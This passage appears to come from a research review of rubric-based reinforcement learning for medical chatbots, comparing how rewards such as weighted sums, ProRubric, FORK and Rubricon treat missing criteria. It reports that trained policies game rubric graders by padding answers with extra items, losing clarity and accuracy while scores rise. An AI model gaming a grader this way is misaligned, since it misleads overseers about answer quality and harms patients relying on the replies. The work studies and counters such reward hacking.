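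Mahmoud and colleagues consider the smaller effects consistent with HealthBench's better balance of criteria. That balance could explain why the rubric scores favored the trained model less strongly, but not why the rubric-free ratings fell less, because those judges weren't given the criteria and the policy wasn't trained on them. The ratings more likely fell less because the policy lengthened its answers less on these conversations.

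A drop of 0.24 on a seven-point scale is modest, and a 56.7% preference is close to an even split. On HealthBench, the trained model's answers were more complete, wordier and somewhat less accurate, and some readers might reasonably prefer them. The RubricHub result is harder to defend as a matter of taste because conciseness and relevance fell so far.

### Single runs, model judges and generated criteria

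Mahmoud and colleagues lacked the computing power to train each combination of subject and grader more than once, so random variation between runs could have affected the size of the effect. This is less of a concern for medicine, because *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained newer Qwen3 models on RubricHub criteria with three random seeds, and two rubric-free judges again preferred the untrained model. However, the paper attributes this result more to adding up separate verdicts than to gaps in the rubric.

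However, those two judges preferred the untrained medical model at very different rates. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. In science they disagreed about which model was better, with DeepSeek choosing the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%. What rubric-free judges prefer can evidently depend on which model does the judging, so the agreement among Mahmoud and colleagues' three judges is reassuring but not conclusive.

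On a separate set of answers, each panel model's marks on individual criteria matched those of medical experts about as well as human graders usually match each other. This comparison supports the panel's use of rubrics, but it doesn't cover the rubric-free ratings, on which the central result depends. No physician compared the trained and untrained models' answers.

The training criteria also differed from HealthBench's physician-written ones in ways that could have shifted the result in either direction. There were more of them, which leaves fewer considerations uncovered but gives the policy more items to earn points for. They also included no penalties, and penalties like those in HealthBench might have discouraged some of the added material. Since Mahmoud and colleagues never trained on physician-written rubrics, their study doesn't show how much of the damage would remain if they had.

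## Whether training carries over to criteria the model never saw

The narrowest improvement from rubric training is a higher score on new conversations graded with the same kind of rubric. A broader improvement would also raise scores on other kinds of criteria, such as HealthBench's consensus criteria, and the broadest would raise scores on tests that use no rubric. Most papers on rubric training report the narrowest improvement, but a model can achieve it while getting worse on the other tests.

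### New conversations, similar rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model with physicians' rubrics, and it scored 34.8%. They also tried training with rubrics written by a language model. The small model then scored 35.9% if the language model was given a reference answer to each question, and 32.0% if it wasn't. All three versions of the small model answered the same 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, and a grader scored them with the physicians' rubrics. Training on a language model's criteria therefore prepared the small model for physicians' criteria about as well as training on physicians' criteria did.

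A one-point difference probably means little here, because a very similar setup scored 37.2% in another of their experiments. Removing every criterion about errors in that experiment left the score at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models are bad at predicting which errors to warn against. The test rubrics may also penalize errors too rarely for such criteria to affect the score.

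In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical dialogues and tested it on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 conversations that are especially difficult for models. For each training dialogue, software retrieved similar cases and criteria from the other 4,000 HealthBench conversations, and a language model used them as examples to write roughly 12 new criteria. The score rose from 7.0 to 27.5 with about 2,000 training dialogues, to 33.6 with 8,000 and to 37.3 with 28,000.

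HealthBench also reports separate scores for criteria on different aspects of an answer:

| Aspect | Untrained | 2,000 dialogues | 28,000 dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.8 | 38.1 | 48.9 |
| Context awareness | 0 | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| Accuracy | 24.1 | 31.8 | 38.1 |
| Instruction following | 45.0 | 43.7 | 49.1 |
| Communication quality | 57.5 | 45.3 | 42.1 |

Completeness rose by 48 points and communication quality fell by 15. Accuracy also rose, but that score is based only on the criteria physicians wrote about accuracy. An answer can meet more of these criteria by including more of the true statements they list, even if it gets other things wrong.

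In a smaller experiment, the trained model scored 17.9 when the rubric writer had the example criteria from HealthBench and 10.7 when it didn't. The examples may have led to better medical criteria or to criteria that resembled the test more closely, and the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026), in *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, found smaller gains when they trained on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. They used 2,000 HealthBench conversations for training and 2,500 others for testing, and compared two ways of using the same rubrics. One was the usual weighted sum as a GRPO reward. The other, called self-distillation, works as follows:

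1. The model writes an answer without seeing the rubric.
2. A second copy of the model, the teacher, has the rubric in its prompt. It computes how likely each possible next token would be at every point in that answer.
3. Training shifts the first copy's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The model therefore gets feedback on every token instead of one number for the whole answer. These are the scores on the test conversations, with the best of four self-distillation variants in the last column:

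| Model | Untrained | Rubric as reward | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.169 | 0.193 | 0.215 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.269 | 0.268 | 0.347 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.141 | 0.116 | 0.213 |

Only one of the three models improved when the rubric was used as a reward, even though GPT-4.1 graded the responses in both training and testing. Each setup had a single training run, so Llama's small decline may not recur. Self-distillation helped all three models, but it doesn't fill gaps in the rubric. If a rubric has no criterion on the dose, it gives the teacher no information about the dose that the student lacks.

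### A short list of reusable criteria

*Health-SCORE* replaces a separate rubric for each conversation with 29 criteria that apply to many conversations. The researchers built the list from the physicians' criteria for HealthBench's health-data tasks, such as writing clinical notes and interpreting test results. Software grouped criteria with similar meanings, and experts corrected the groups, removed outliers and settled on one general criterion for each group. Two experts checked 500 of the group assignments and judged 95% correct.

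For each conversation, a language model rates the relevance of each of the 29 criteria and keeps the highly rated ones, 11.5 on average. The reward adds 1 for every wanted behavior that is present, subtracts 1 for every unwanted one, and divides the total by the number of criteria kept. Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 with this selection step, but only 0.051 when all 29 criteria applied to every conversation.

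Some of the reusable criteria address errors that a physician might not think to list each time. One forbids adding clinical information that the user has not reported. In one published example, a user asks for a note about a child's ear infection. The untrained Qwen3-32B adds possible examination findings, including a bulging eardrum, and scores −0.25. After training, the model uses only the reported facts and scores 0.82.

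Other criteria are too general to help much. One requires the correct diagnosis without naming it, so the grader has to know the diagnosis. Another requires a combination therapy, which makes sense for some patients but would be wrong for many others. That criterion appears to be left over from particular cases.

After training on the reusable criteria, Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 on held-out health-data conversations graded with the physicians' rubrics. It scored 0.321 after training on criteria that a model wrote for each prompt, and 0.278 after training on a single criterion about following instructions. The paper describes the reusable-criteria result as competitive with training on physicians' rubrics.

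This test may not be fully independent of the training criteria. The 500 checked assignments were a tenth of the total, so there were about 5,000 in all. That is about the number of criteria in the full health-data set, which has 477 conversations with an average of 10.5 criteria each. The 29 criteria therefore seem to draw on the rubrics of the test conversations as well as the training ones. The effect of this overlap is probably small, since 29 general statements can't contain many answers to individual cases.

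*Health-SCORE* also tested its trained models on HealthBench Hard and on CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark in English translation with its own criteria for safety and effectiveness. CSEDB is the more demanding test of transfer, because HealthBench Hard has the same source and style as the training data. The paper reports that rewards based on its criteria gave the best CSEDB results at both model sizes. However, its tabulated CSEDB scores appear to come from models that were given the criteria in their prompts, not trained on them. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 0.418 with selected criteria in its prompt and 0.263 with all 29. These figures support choosing relevant criteria, but they don't measure how much a model retains from training.

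### Consensus criteria held out from training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, tests the second kind of transfer directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on RubricHub's medical prompts, using a weighted sum of the criteria as the reward. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded the model's HealthBench answers on the conversation-specific criteria and, separately, on the consensus criteria, which were not used in training. The results are averages over three training runs.

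The score on conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern, with its consensus score falling from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and tested them every 50 steps, most of the drop came early. The consensus score fell from about 56 to 36 by the first test and ended near 24.

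One test conversation is just "My baby has a fever." Two consensus criteria apply, each worth 5 points. The first requires the answer to say clearly how urgently to seek care, without alarming the parent or burying the advice in text. The second requires it either to ask for the missing details that determine whether this is an emergency or to explain what to do in each likely situation. The trained model wrote 10,890 characters, and the grader judged that it met neither criterion. The right advice may well be somewhere in the answer, but the criteria require advice that a worried person can find and act on.

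The score fell under all three graders, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the grader. Under Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training grader, it fell only 8.2 points, from 78.0 to 69.8. Under GPT-5.6-luna, it fell about 19 points, from 33.7 to 14.4. Under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it fell 28 points, but this estimate is somewhat uncertain because, on a set of answers physicians had already marked, the model's marks matched the physicians' slightly less often than the physicians' marks matched one another.

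The researchers' edits to the untrained model's answers suggest why this happens. Naming an extra rubric item raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, so an answer with both edits can score higher than the original. Adding correct detail that the user had not asked for raised the score by 22.7 points. Because the score is a weighted sum, meeting easy criteria can make up for failing hard ones, so a reminder to drink fluids can offset a missed emergency.

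### Grouping criteria that must all hold

The paper's remedy, called ProRubric, changes how the verdicts combine. It sorts the criteria for a prompt into groups, and a group earns its points only if the answer satisfies every criterion in it. If group $k$ contains the criteria in the set $I_k$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

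Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Complying with a negative criterion means avoiding the unwanted behavior. The product is 1 only when every $q_i$ in the group is 1, so an answer that fails any criterion in the group loses all of the group's points, $W_k$.

An invented rubric for the baby with a fever has two groups of criteria, worth 15 points in total. In the urgency group, saying when a fever needs emergency care and asking the baby's age are worth 5 points each. In the home-care group, a criterion on fluids is worth 3 points and one on light clothing is worth 2.

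Suppose one answer meets both urgency criteria but omits home care. Another explains when to seek emergency care and covers fluids and clothing, but doesn't ask the baby's age. Under a weighted sum, both score 10/15, or 0.67. With grouping, the first still scores 0.67, but the second gets only the 5 points for home care, or 0.33.

Grouping also changes what the policy gains from learning to meet a criterion. If the policy satisfies each criterion independently with probability $p_i$, then the gain in expected reward from raising $p_i$ is

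$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in I_k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

In the example, a policy that starts asking the baby's age in every answer gains 0.33 under a weighted sum, regardless of what else it writes. Grouping rewards the question mostly when it completes a group, so the same change gains 0.60 if 90% of the policy's answers already contain the emergency advice, but only 0.07 if 10% do.

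Neither reward would notice a tenfold overdose of fever medicine in the first answer, because no criterion mentions the dose.

The full method therefore adds a failure clause to each group, describing something that makes an answer fail the whole group whatever else it contains. Once, before training, a language model sorts 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a paragraph that ends with the failure clause. During training, the grader reads each paragraph and returns one verdict, rather than marking the criteria separately and multiplying the marks.

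In one example, a person has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria, which become four groups: recognizing the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), tests to expect (36) and clear communication (20). An answer fails the first group if it presents the situation as not urgent. It fails the second if it mentions only harmless causes or states one definite diagnosis.

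These clauses changed the reward for the edited answers. The weighted sum had not penalized recommending an unnecessary, high-risk test, but ProRubric deducted 5.8 points for it. ProRubric still deducted only 2.2 points for deleting the key advice, surprisingly little for a method designed to protect that advice. Part of the reason may be that an answer that already fails a group can't lose that group's points again.

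The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with several versions of the reward:

| Reward used in training | Consensus criteria | Conversation-specific criteria | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
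| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, one criterion added | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

ProRubric did better than the weighted sum on both kinds of criteria, but its consensus score was still 17 points below the untrained model's, and its answers were still more than three times as long. For the baby with a fever, its answer was 5,277 characters long and met both criteria.

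### Missing criteria or the weighted sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the decline to adding up separate verdicts, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar decline to what the rubrics leave out. Their explanation suggests writing better criteria, while the paper's suggests using a better formula to combine the verdicts.

The clearest evidence that the formula for combining verdicts matters comes from the version that groups the original criteria without changing their wording. Training with a weighted sum lowered the score on the consensus criteria by 28.1 points, and grouping recovered 8.9 of those points, about a third. The three grouped runs scored between 31.9 and 38.8, and the three weighted-sum runs between 24.3 and 28.4, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference. At the larger model size, grouping recovered 11.4 of the 33 points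 lost.

Two versions recovered slightly more, but they are weaker evidence because they change more than the formula. ProRubric's failure clauses can cover errors that the original criteria missed. Without most of these clauses, it scored 34.5, almost the same as word-for-word grouping. The version with one overall rating lets the grader mark down an answer for a fault that isn't listed.

Another experiment in the paper supports the other explanation, Mahmoud and colleagues' suspicion that the rubrics were missing a criterion. The researchers kept the weighted sum and added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This raised the consensus score from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. They reasonably leave the criterion out of their method because it is almost the same as the consensus criteria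 used for testing, but adding it still recovered 29% of the loss.

The added criterion made up between a sixth and a third of the total weight, and the grader applied it crudely. It marked the criterion as unmet for 54% of the untrained model's answers. Deleting an answer's key sentence raised that share to only 57%, while adding terms from the rubric raised it to 82%. The criterion therefore mainly discouraged extra material, and it might do little to discourage missing decisions or wrong facts.

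ProRubric alone raised the score by 10.8 points, and the added criterion alone raised it by 8.2. Together they raised it by 17.1 points to 43.1, which recovers about 60% of the loss. This gain is not far below the sum of the separate gains, and it would have been much smaller if both changes corrected the same problem. Both causes therefore seem to contribute to the loss.

The paper attributes what ProRubric fails to recover to the groups' points still being added together, which lets a policy earn more by including extra material that completes another group. One of the paper's results makes this doubtful. When the researchers merged all the criteria into a single group, leaving nothing to add up, the consensus score was 36.9, practically the same as ProRubric's 36.8. The comparison isn't perfect, because most sets of sampled answers then received identical rewards, which gave the policy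 less to learn from. But a policy that learns less should also stay closer to the untrained model's 54.1, and this one didn't. A simpler explanation is that almost nothing in these rubrics discourages unnecessary material, so an answer can satisfy a whole group and still be three times as long as it should be.

Tests gave little support to several other possible causes. Halving the length limit shortened the answers by 42% but raised the consensus score by only about a point. Tripling the weight of the most important criteria, while removing points for formatting and duplicates, left the score at 25.3, which suggests that better weights may not solve the problem. A strong penalty for drifting from the untrained model brought the score back to 49.3 but shrank the gain on conversation-specific criteria to less than 2 points.

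Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate finished answers, gave the best consensus score. Qwen3-4B trained on RubricHub's answers reached 66.3, 12 points above the untrained model, and scored about as well as ProRubric on the conversation-specific criteria. Each answer had the best rubric score out of six attempts, so the same kind of rubric can evidently help select good examples. But Bablani and colleagues note that the answers came from GPT-5.1, a far more capable model. A small model that imitates them also picks up habits that no rubric required, perhaps including when to stop. The result shows that RubricHub's data can improve a model, but it doesn't separate the effect of the formula from that of the missing criteria.

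None of these experiments measured factual errors. The consensus criteria in the fever example concern clarity, urgency and missing context, and grouping might improve responses on all three without making a wrong dose less likely.

### Rubrics by physicians instead of models

Language models wrote the RubricHub criteria, so the collapse on consensus criteria is only indirect evidence about lists written by one physician, which are usually shorter and can include penalties.

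Bablani and colleagues provide the closest comparison, since they used physicians' rubrics as a GRPO reward. They report a cluster-level score on HealthBench Hard, which appears to cover the consensus criteria. The score rose from 0.503 to 0.535 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.698 to 0.706 for Qwen2.5-14B, and fell from 0.532 to 0.515 for Llama. None of the scores collapsed, but these models had also gained very little on the rest of HealthBench, so training may not have changed them enough to do harm. Bablani and colleagues also don't report removing the consensus criteria from the training rubrics, so this may not have been a test on unseen criteria.

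In *Health-SCORE*, training on physicians' rubrics for health-data tasks shortened the average answer from 683 to 425 tokens, whereas RubricHub training made answers almost four times as long. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because clinical notes have a natural length, unlike answers to questions about a fever. Still, rewarding a model for meeting criteria evidently doesn't always make its answers longer. A direct test would train two policies on the same conversations, one with physicians' criteria and the other with model-written criteria, and grade both on consensus criteria that neither had seen.

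### Tests without a rubric

Multiple-choice questions have an answer key, so gaps in a rubric can't affect the test score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses MedQA, a set of medical exam questions:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 69.0 |
| Weighted sum | 62.6 | 68.9 |
| ProRubric | 65.1 | 69.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.5 | 67.8 |

With the weighted sum, the smaller model's exam score fell 2.6 points and the larger model's hardly fell. With ProRubric, both scores stayed about the same. These changes are small compared with the 28-point fall on consensus criteria, which suggests that the models kept most of their medical knowledge but became worse at using it in a reply. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, produced the best consensus score and the worst exam results.

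Other tests of this kind show few side effects and few benefits. Bablani and colleagues found no material change in general knowledge, school mathematics or resistance to common misconceptions after training on physicians' rubrics, although some of their self-distilled models followed instructions less reliably. But on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gunjal and colleagues found that policies trained with rubrics scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than those trained with an overall rating. That training may have carried over to questions with a single right answer because many science criteria require a particular result or step of reasoning.

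Judges that work without a rubric come closer than an exam to measuring whether a reply would help a worried parent. Two such judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, preferred the untrained Qwen3-4B to the model trained with a weighted sum, but they disagreed about the ProRubric model. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the ProRubric model over the untrained one in 67% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained one in 80%. Both judges had instructions to consider unnecessary length, but they may have weighed it differently against the extra content.

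When both policies were limited to 2,048 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers to the weighted sum's in 83% of the medical pairs that had a clear winner. ProRubric is therefore the better of the two methods for training on these criteria, but whether its answers are better than the untrained model's depends on the judge.

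## Ways to catch what the criteria miss

Grouping criteria, or withholding credit until an answer meets enough of them, changes how the verdicts combine. Failure clauses cover only the errors their author thinks of. Other remedies have the grader look for things the physician did not write down. These need another source of medical knowledge, which may be the grader itself, a search engine or a model that writes extra criteria.

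### A criterion for each type of error

Farrow and colleagues turned each of their 13 error types into a criterion worth −7 points, the average penalty in the HealthBench rubrics they sampled. The criterion for dosage errors, for instance, penalizes recommending the right treatment with the wrong dose or schedule, but names no drug or number. GPT-4.1 applied all 13 criteria to o3's 500 original answers and to the 1,921 versions with inserted errors.

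The matching criterion caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence, 86.4% of over-triage and 61.8% of treatment errors. The table compares these criteria with HealthBench's own rubrics on the same pairs. Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which the altered answer did worse minus the percentage in which the original did worse, so zero means no ability to tell them apart:

| Error type | HealthBench rubric | Criterion for that error type |
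|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | 3.2 | 89.4 |
| Over-triage | 35.0 | 86.4 |
| Treatment error | 54.9 | 61.8 |
| Additional diagnosis | 4.8 | 59.5 |
| Missed contraindication | 52.1 | 56.8 |
| Under-triage | 69.1 | 43.6 |
| Dosage error | 8.3 | 29.5 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 18.6 | 27.1 |
| Threshold error | 3.5 | 14.9 |
| Overconfidence | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Omission | 23.0 | 2.2 |
| Overgeneralization | 10.4 | 0.9 |

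The new criteria helped most with fabricated evidence, additional diagnoses and over-triage. They helped less with doses and thresholds, because a grader can't recognize a wrong number without the correct one. To catch an omission, the grader had to identify the missing step on its own, which it almost never did. The physicians' rubrics did better on omissions and under-triage, so the new criteria could supplement them but not replace them.

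The thirteenth criterion, on failing to ask for needed information, was unusable because the grader marked it as met in about 45% of the original answers. The grader marked each of the other criteria as met in fewer than 2% of the originals, which looks like a very low false-alarm rate.

The criterion for fabricated evidence works less well than it appears to. The researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 altered answers with real ones published after 2024, which they had verified by hand. GPT-4.1 flagged 29 of the 30, in one case on the grounds that the study had to be fictional because 2026 was in the future. It also flagged eight of ten answers with real studies from before 2024. The criterion therefore seems to detect mainly whether an answer cites a particular study, even if that study is real. The original answers may have gone unflagged because few of them cited one. A policy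 trained with this penalty would probably learn to stop citing evidence.

The grader also confused types of error. Among answers with treatment errors, 72.5% triggered at least one criterion meant for a different type. The type assigned to an error doesn't affect the score when all penalties are equal, but an answer can lose 14 points or more for a single error.

Adding 13 criteria more than doubles the length of the average HealthBench rubric, and so the number of marks the grader has to give. Grading already accounted for $631 of the $918 that Farrow and colleagues spent on the main HealthBench experiment. A more basic limitation is that they based the criteria on the same 13 types of error that they inserted, so other types might still go unpenalized.

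### Checking claims against search results

The second remedy that Farrow and colleagues tried doesn't depend on a list of errors. It is a simplified version of the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, a fact-checking method from Google DeepMind, and has three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 splits the answer into separate claims, about 32 on average.
2. It turns each claim into a Google search query.
3. It reads the results and decides whether they support the claim.

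The same model normally grades HealthBench, so here it has more evidence but is no more capable. The researchers tested the method on 380 pairs that the HealthBench rubrics had scored as ties. They left out omissions because a deleted sentence leaves no claim to check.

The first step isolated the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of pairs, and the last step flagged 87.5% of those claims as unsupported. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall detection rate of about 78% for errors the rubrics had missed completely.

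The check caught all 35 cases of fabricated evidence, 30 of 36 dosage errors and 22 of 36 threshold errors. It caught only 20 of 36 cases of over-triage, mostly because the first step often failed to isolate them. Advice to go to hospital immediately may be harder to treat as a factual claim because it is an instruction.

The check also flagged 55.3% of the original answers, but this isn't a false-alarm rate because nobody had verified those answers. Some of the flagged claims may have been wrong. Others may have been true but labeled "unsupported" because the search results didn't back them up. Clinicians would have to review the flagged claims to tell which were wrong.

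It is also unclear what the 55.3% measures. The main text of the paper describes it as the share of original answers with flagged claims, but a note to the detailed results describes it as the same check applied to the original version of the altered claim. If the figure covers all 32 or so claims in an answer, flagging 2.5% of claims at random would be enough to produce it ($1 - 0.975^{32} \approx 0.56$). If it covers only one claim per answer, the check rejected more than half of the statements before anyone altered them, which makes flagging 87.5% afterwards much less impressive.

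Another obstacle is the number of searches that fact-checking requires. A training run that samples 16 answers per prompt would need about 500 searches for each one. Farrow and colleagues considered switching to MedScore, a fact-checker that can use a medical library instead of the open web. They dropped the idea because MedScore split each answer into about 170 claims and the full library needed around 300 GB of memory.

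### General criteria and heavier weights

A simpler option is to grade correctness directly. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, added two generic criteria to every rubric, one requiring every claim in the answer to be correct and the other requiring every part of it to be necessary. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the RubricHub medical prompts that Mahmoud and colleagues had used, then had GPT-5.4 compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's.

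With the usual weighted sum, GPT-5.4 chose the trained model on only 3.1% of prompts. Adding the two criteria raised this to 4.3%. Like any criterion of this kind, each lowers the score for the first false claim or unnecessary sentence but not for later ones.

Another version kept the original criteria but had a language model increase the weights of the absence-based ones, sometimes to several times the highest original weight in the rubric. GPT-5.4 preferred the model trained on this rubric on 8.5% of prompts, and that model's answers were almost as long as before. Increasing the weights can make a policy follow existing criteria more closely, but it can't penalize errors that no criterion covers.

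### A precision objective

Ryu and colleagues point out that the usual reward measures recall, meaning how much of the wanted content an answer contains. Their own reward, FORK, also measures precision, meaning how much of the answer's content is worth having.

A model first splits the answer into units of roughly one sentence. For every criterion the answer meets, the grader identifies the sentences that helped to meet it, and those sentences share one credit equally. If three sentences make the same point, each gets a third of a credit. The grader then chooses a minimum credit for that answer, and sentences that reach it count as necessary. Separately, it judges whether each sentence is factually correct. With $n$ sentences, precision is

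$$\mathrm{Prec} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i C_i$$

where $N_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is necessary and $C_i$ is 1 if it is correct. The reward combines precision with recall, the share of the rubric's points that the answer earned:

$$r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\mathrm{Prec}\cdot\mathrm{Rec}}{\beta^2\,\mathrm{Prec}+\mathrm{Rec}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, precision and recall count equally, and a larger $\beta$ gives recall more weight. The formula is a weighted harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low. When Ryu and colleagues used a simple average instead, the policy gained precision but lost much of its recall.

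The earlier example of ten extra claims shows how the incentive changes. Suppose an answer has 20 sentences, 12 of them necessary and correct, and meets 13 of 26 equally weighted criteria. Its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.50, and its reward with $\beta = 1$ is 0.55. The policy then adds ten sentences, each with a 20% chance of meeting a new criterion and a 10% chance of being false. On average, recall rises to 0.58, but precision drops to about 0.46 and the reward falls to 0.51. Under a weighted sum, the same padding would raise the reward.

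The table shows the results of training with different rewards. "Overall preference" rewards an answer when the grader prefers it to the untrained model's. "Precision, judged directly" replaces the credits with a simple question to the grader about whether each sentence is necessary. The last two columns show how often GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model to the untrained one:

| Reward used in training | Recall | Precision | Length in characters | Preferred, RubricHub | Preferred, HealthBench |
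|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – | – |
| Weighted sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Two generic criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| Heavier absence-based criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 9,106 | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| Criteria added during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 8,736 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
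| Precision, judged directly | 33.8 | 47.7 | 4,312 | 44.0% | 63.4% |
| Precision, with credits (FORK) | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

FORK's recall was about three points lower than the weighted sum's. With $\beta = 1.25$, it matched the weighted sum's recall of 35.8 and still had a precision of 49.0.

The row for precision judged directly covers correctness and necessity, as the two generic criteria do, but for each sentence instead of the whole answer. This change raised the preference rate from 4.3% to 44.0% and halved the length of the answers. The formula changed too, but the main reason is probably that every unnecessary or false sentence was now penalized.

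On GPT-5.4's seven-point scale, factual correctness was 4.90 for the untrained model, 3.77 after training with the weighted sum, and 4.81 after training with FORK. The precision objective prevented most of the loss of accuracy but didn't make the model more accurate than before training. Much of what the objective removed was repetition. When asked about a cough and allergies, the weighted-sum model ended its answer with "Stay well!" and then started again several times, listing the same antihistamines.

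The preference rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. With a different prompt, GPT-5.4 preferred FORK with $\beta = 1$ to the untrained model in 84.8% of RubricHub comparisons, and preferred the version judged directly to the untrained model in 84.6%, so the apparent benefit of the credit system disappeared.

### What the precision objective does to gaps

FORK uses the rubric to determine which sentences are necessary, so it makes missing criteria more harmful. If an answer to the neck-strain question asks whether the pain began after a fall, and no criterion covers this, a weighted sum would simply give the sentence no credit, whereas FORK counts it as unnecessary and lowers the reward. RubricHub's long rubrics limit the damage, but a HealthBench Professional rubric has only about two criteria, so much of a good answer could count as unnecessary.

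Ryu and colleagues tested the necessity judgments by deleting sentences from 40 answers, starting with those judged unnecessary. Recall hardly fell until 40% of the sentences were gone. But they measured recall with the same rubrics that had determined which sentences were necessary, so the test can't show whether a patient would have missed the deleted sentences.

The objective also treats errors unevenly. If a sentence contributes to no criterion, $N_i$ is 0, so the product is 0 whether the sentence is right or wrong. Two answers that differ only in a dose in such a sentence get the same reward. The objective gives the policy an incentive to delete the sentence but not to correct it. If the sentence does help to meet a criterion, a wrong dose reduces its contribution to 0, but so does a harmless error in an equally useful sentence, and the loss is the same.

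FORK also depends on the training grader's medical knowledge, because the grader doesn't look anything up. On 40 test answers, its judgments of factual correctness correlated at 0.70 with the majority judgment of three frontier models. Besides marking the criteria, the grader also has to split every answer, match sentences to criteria, set the threshold and check each sentence, for all 16 answers to a prompt.

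### Looking for gaps before the rubric is used

Another approach is to find the missing criteria and add them. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, describe a procedure for doing this with any capable language model. The model drafts five rubrics for a prompt, and software keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. Four steps then add criteria:

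1. The model takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts.
2. It breaks the prompt into requirements and writes a criterion for any that the rubric doesn't fully cover.
3. It writes deliberately poor answers that the rubric might still score well. A reviewing model, which doesn't see the rubric, lists their defects, and the defects not yet covered become criteria.
4. It writes an answer meant to satisfy the whole rubric, and the reviewing model lists what is still missing.

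A final step removes criteria that seem misleading. Tkachenko and colleagues tested the generated rubric by ranking answers from eight models with it and with an expert's rubric, then calculating the correlation between the two rankings. The average correlation over four benchmarks, including HealthBench, was 0.362 both before and after the second step, 0.388 after the third, 0.395 after the fourth and 0.408 after the removals.

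The second step added fewer than one criterion per rubric on average, whereas the third added almost four. The drafts had probably covered most of what the prompts asked for. A prompt about a sore neck shows that the answer should discuss posture, but it doesn't list the painkillers an answer might recommend or the doses it might get wrong. Reading poor answers can reveal such errors if the model makes them and the reviewer recognizes them.

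The procedure also tends to drop criteria for rare errors. The first step ignores any criterion that all the sample answers pass, and the authors say that a rubric shouldn't include basic criteria that any existing model would meet. That makes sense for ranking models, but it would probably exclude a criterion against a tenfold overdose, because nearly every answer would pass it. The removal step also deletes a criterion if the stronger model fails it noticeably more often than the weaker one. If stronger models write longer answers and so make more errors of some kind, this step could delete the criterion that detects those errors.

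Tkachenko and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B with these rubrics. On 500 held-out HealthBench conversations, it scored 4.5% higher, in relative terms, than the same model trained with rubrics from the best competing method. But this test and the rankings use the experts' rubrics as the standard, so a new criterion that catches an error the physicians overlooked gets no credit in either and could lower the correlation.

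Choosing among the five drafts takes about 2,500 grader marks per conversation, because the grader checks eight sample answers three times against each draft's roughly 21 criteria. This only has to be done once. The authors still recommend that experts review the finished rubrics.

### Looking for gaps during training

OnlineRubrics, which Rezaei and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds criteria as the policy trains. As Ryu and colleagues describe it, a language model compares the current policy's answers with those of a control model at every training step and writes criteria to complement the existing ones. The method can therefore respond to mistakes that nobody predicted, including behaviors the policy learns only because the reward encourages them.

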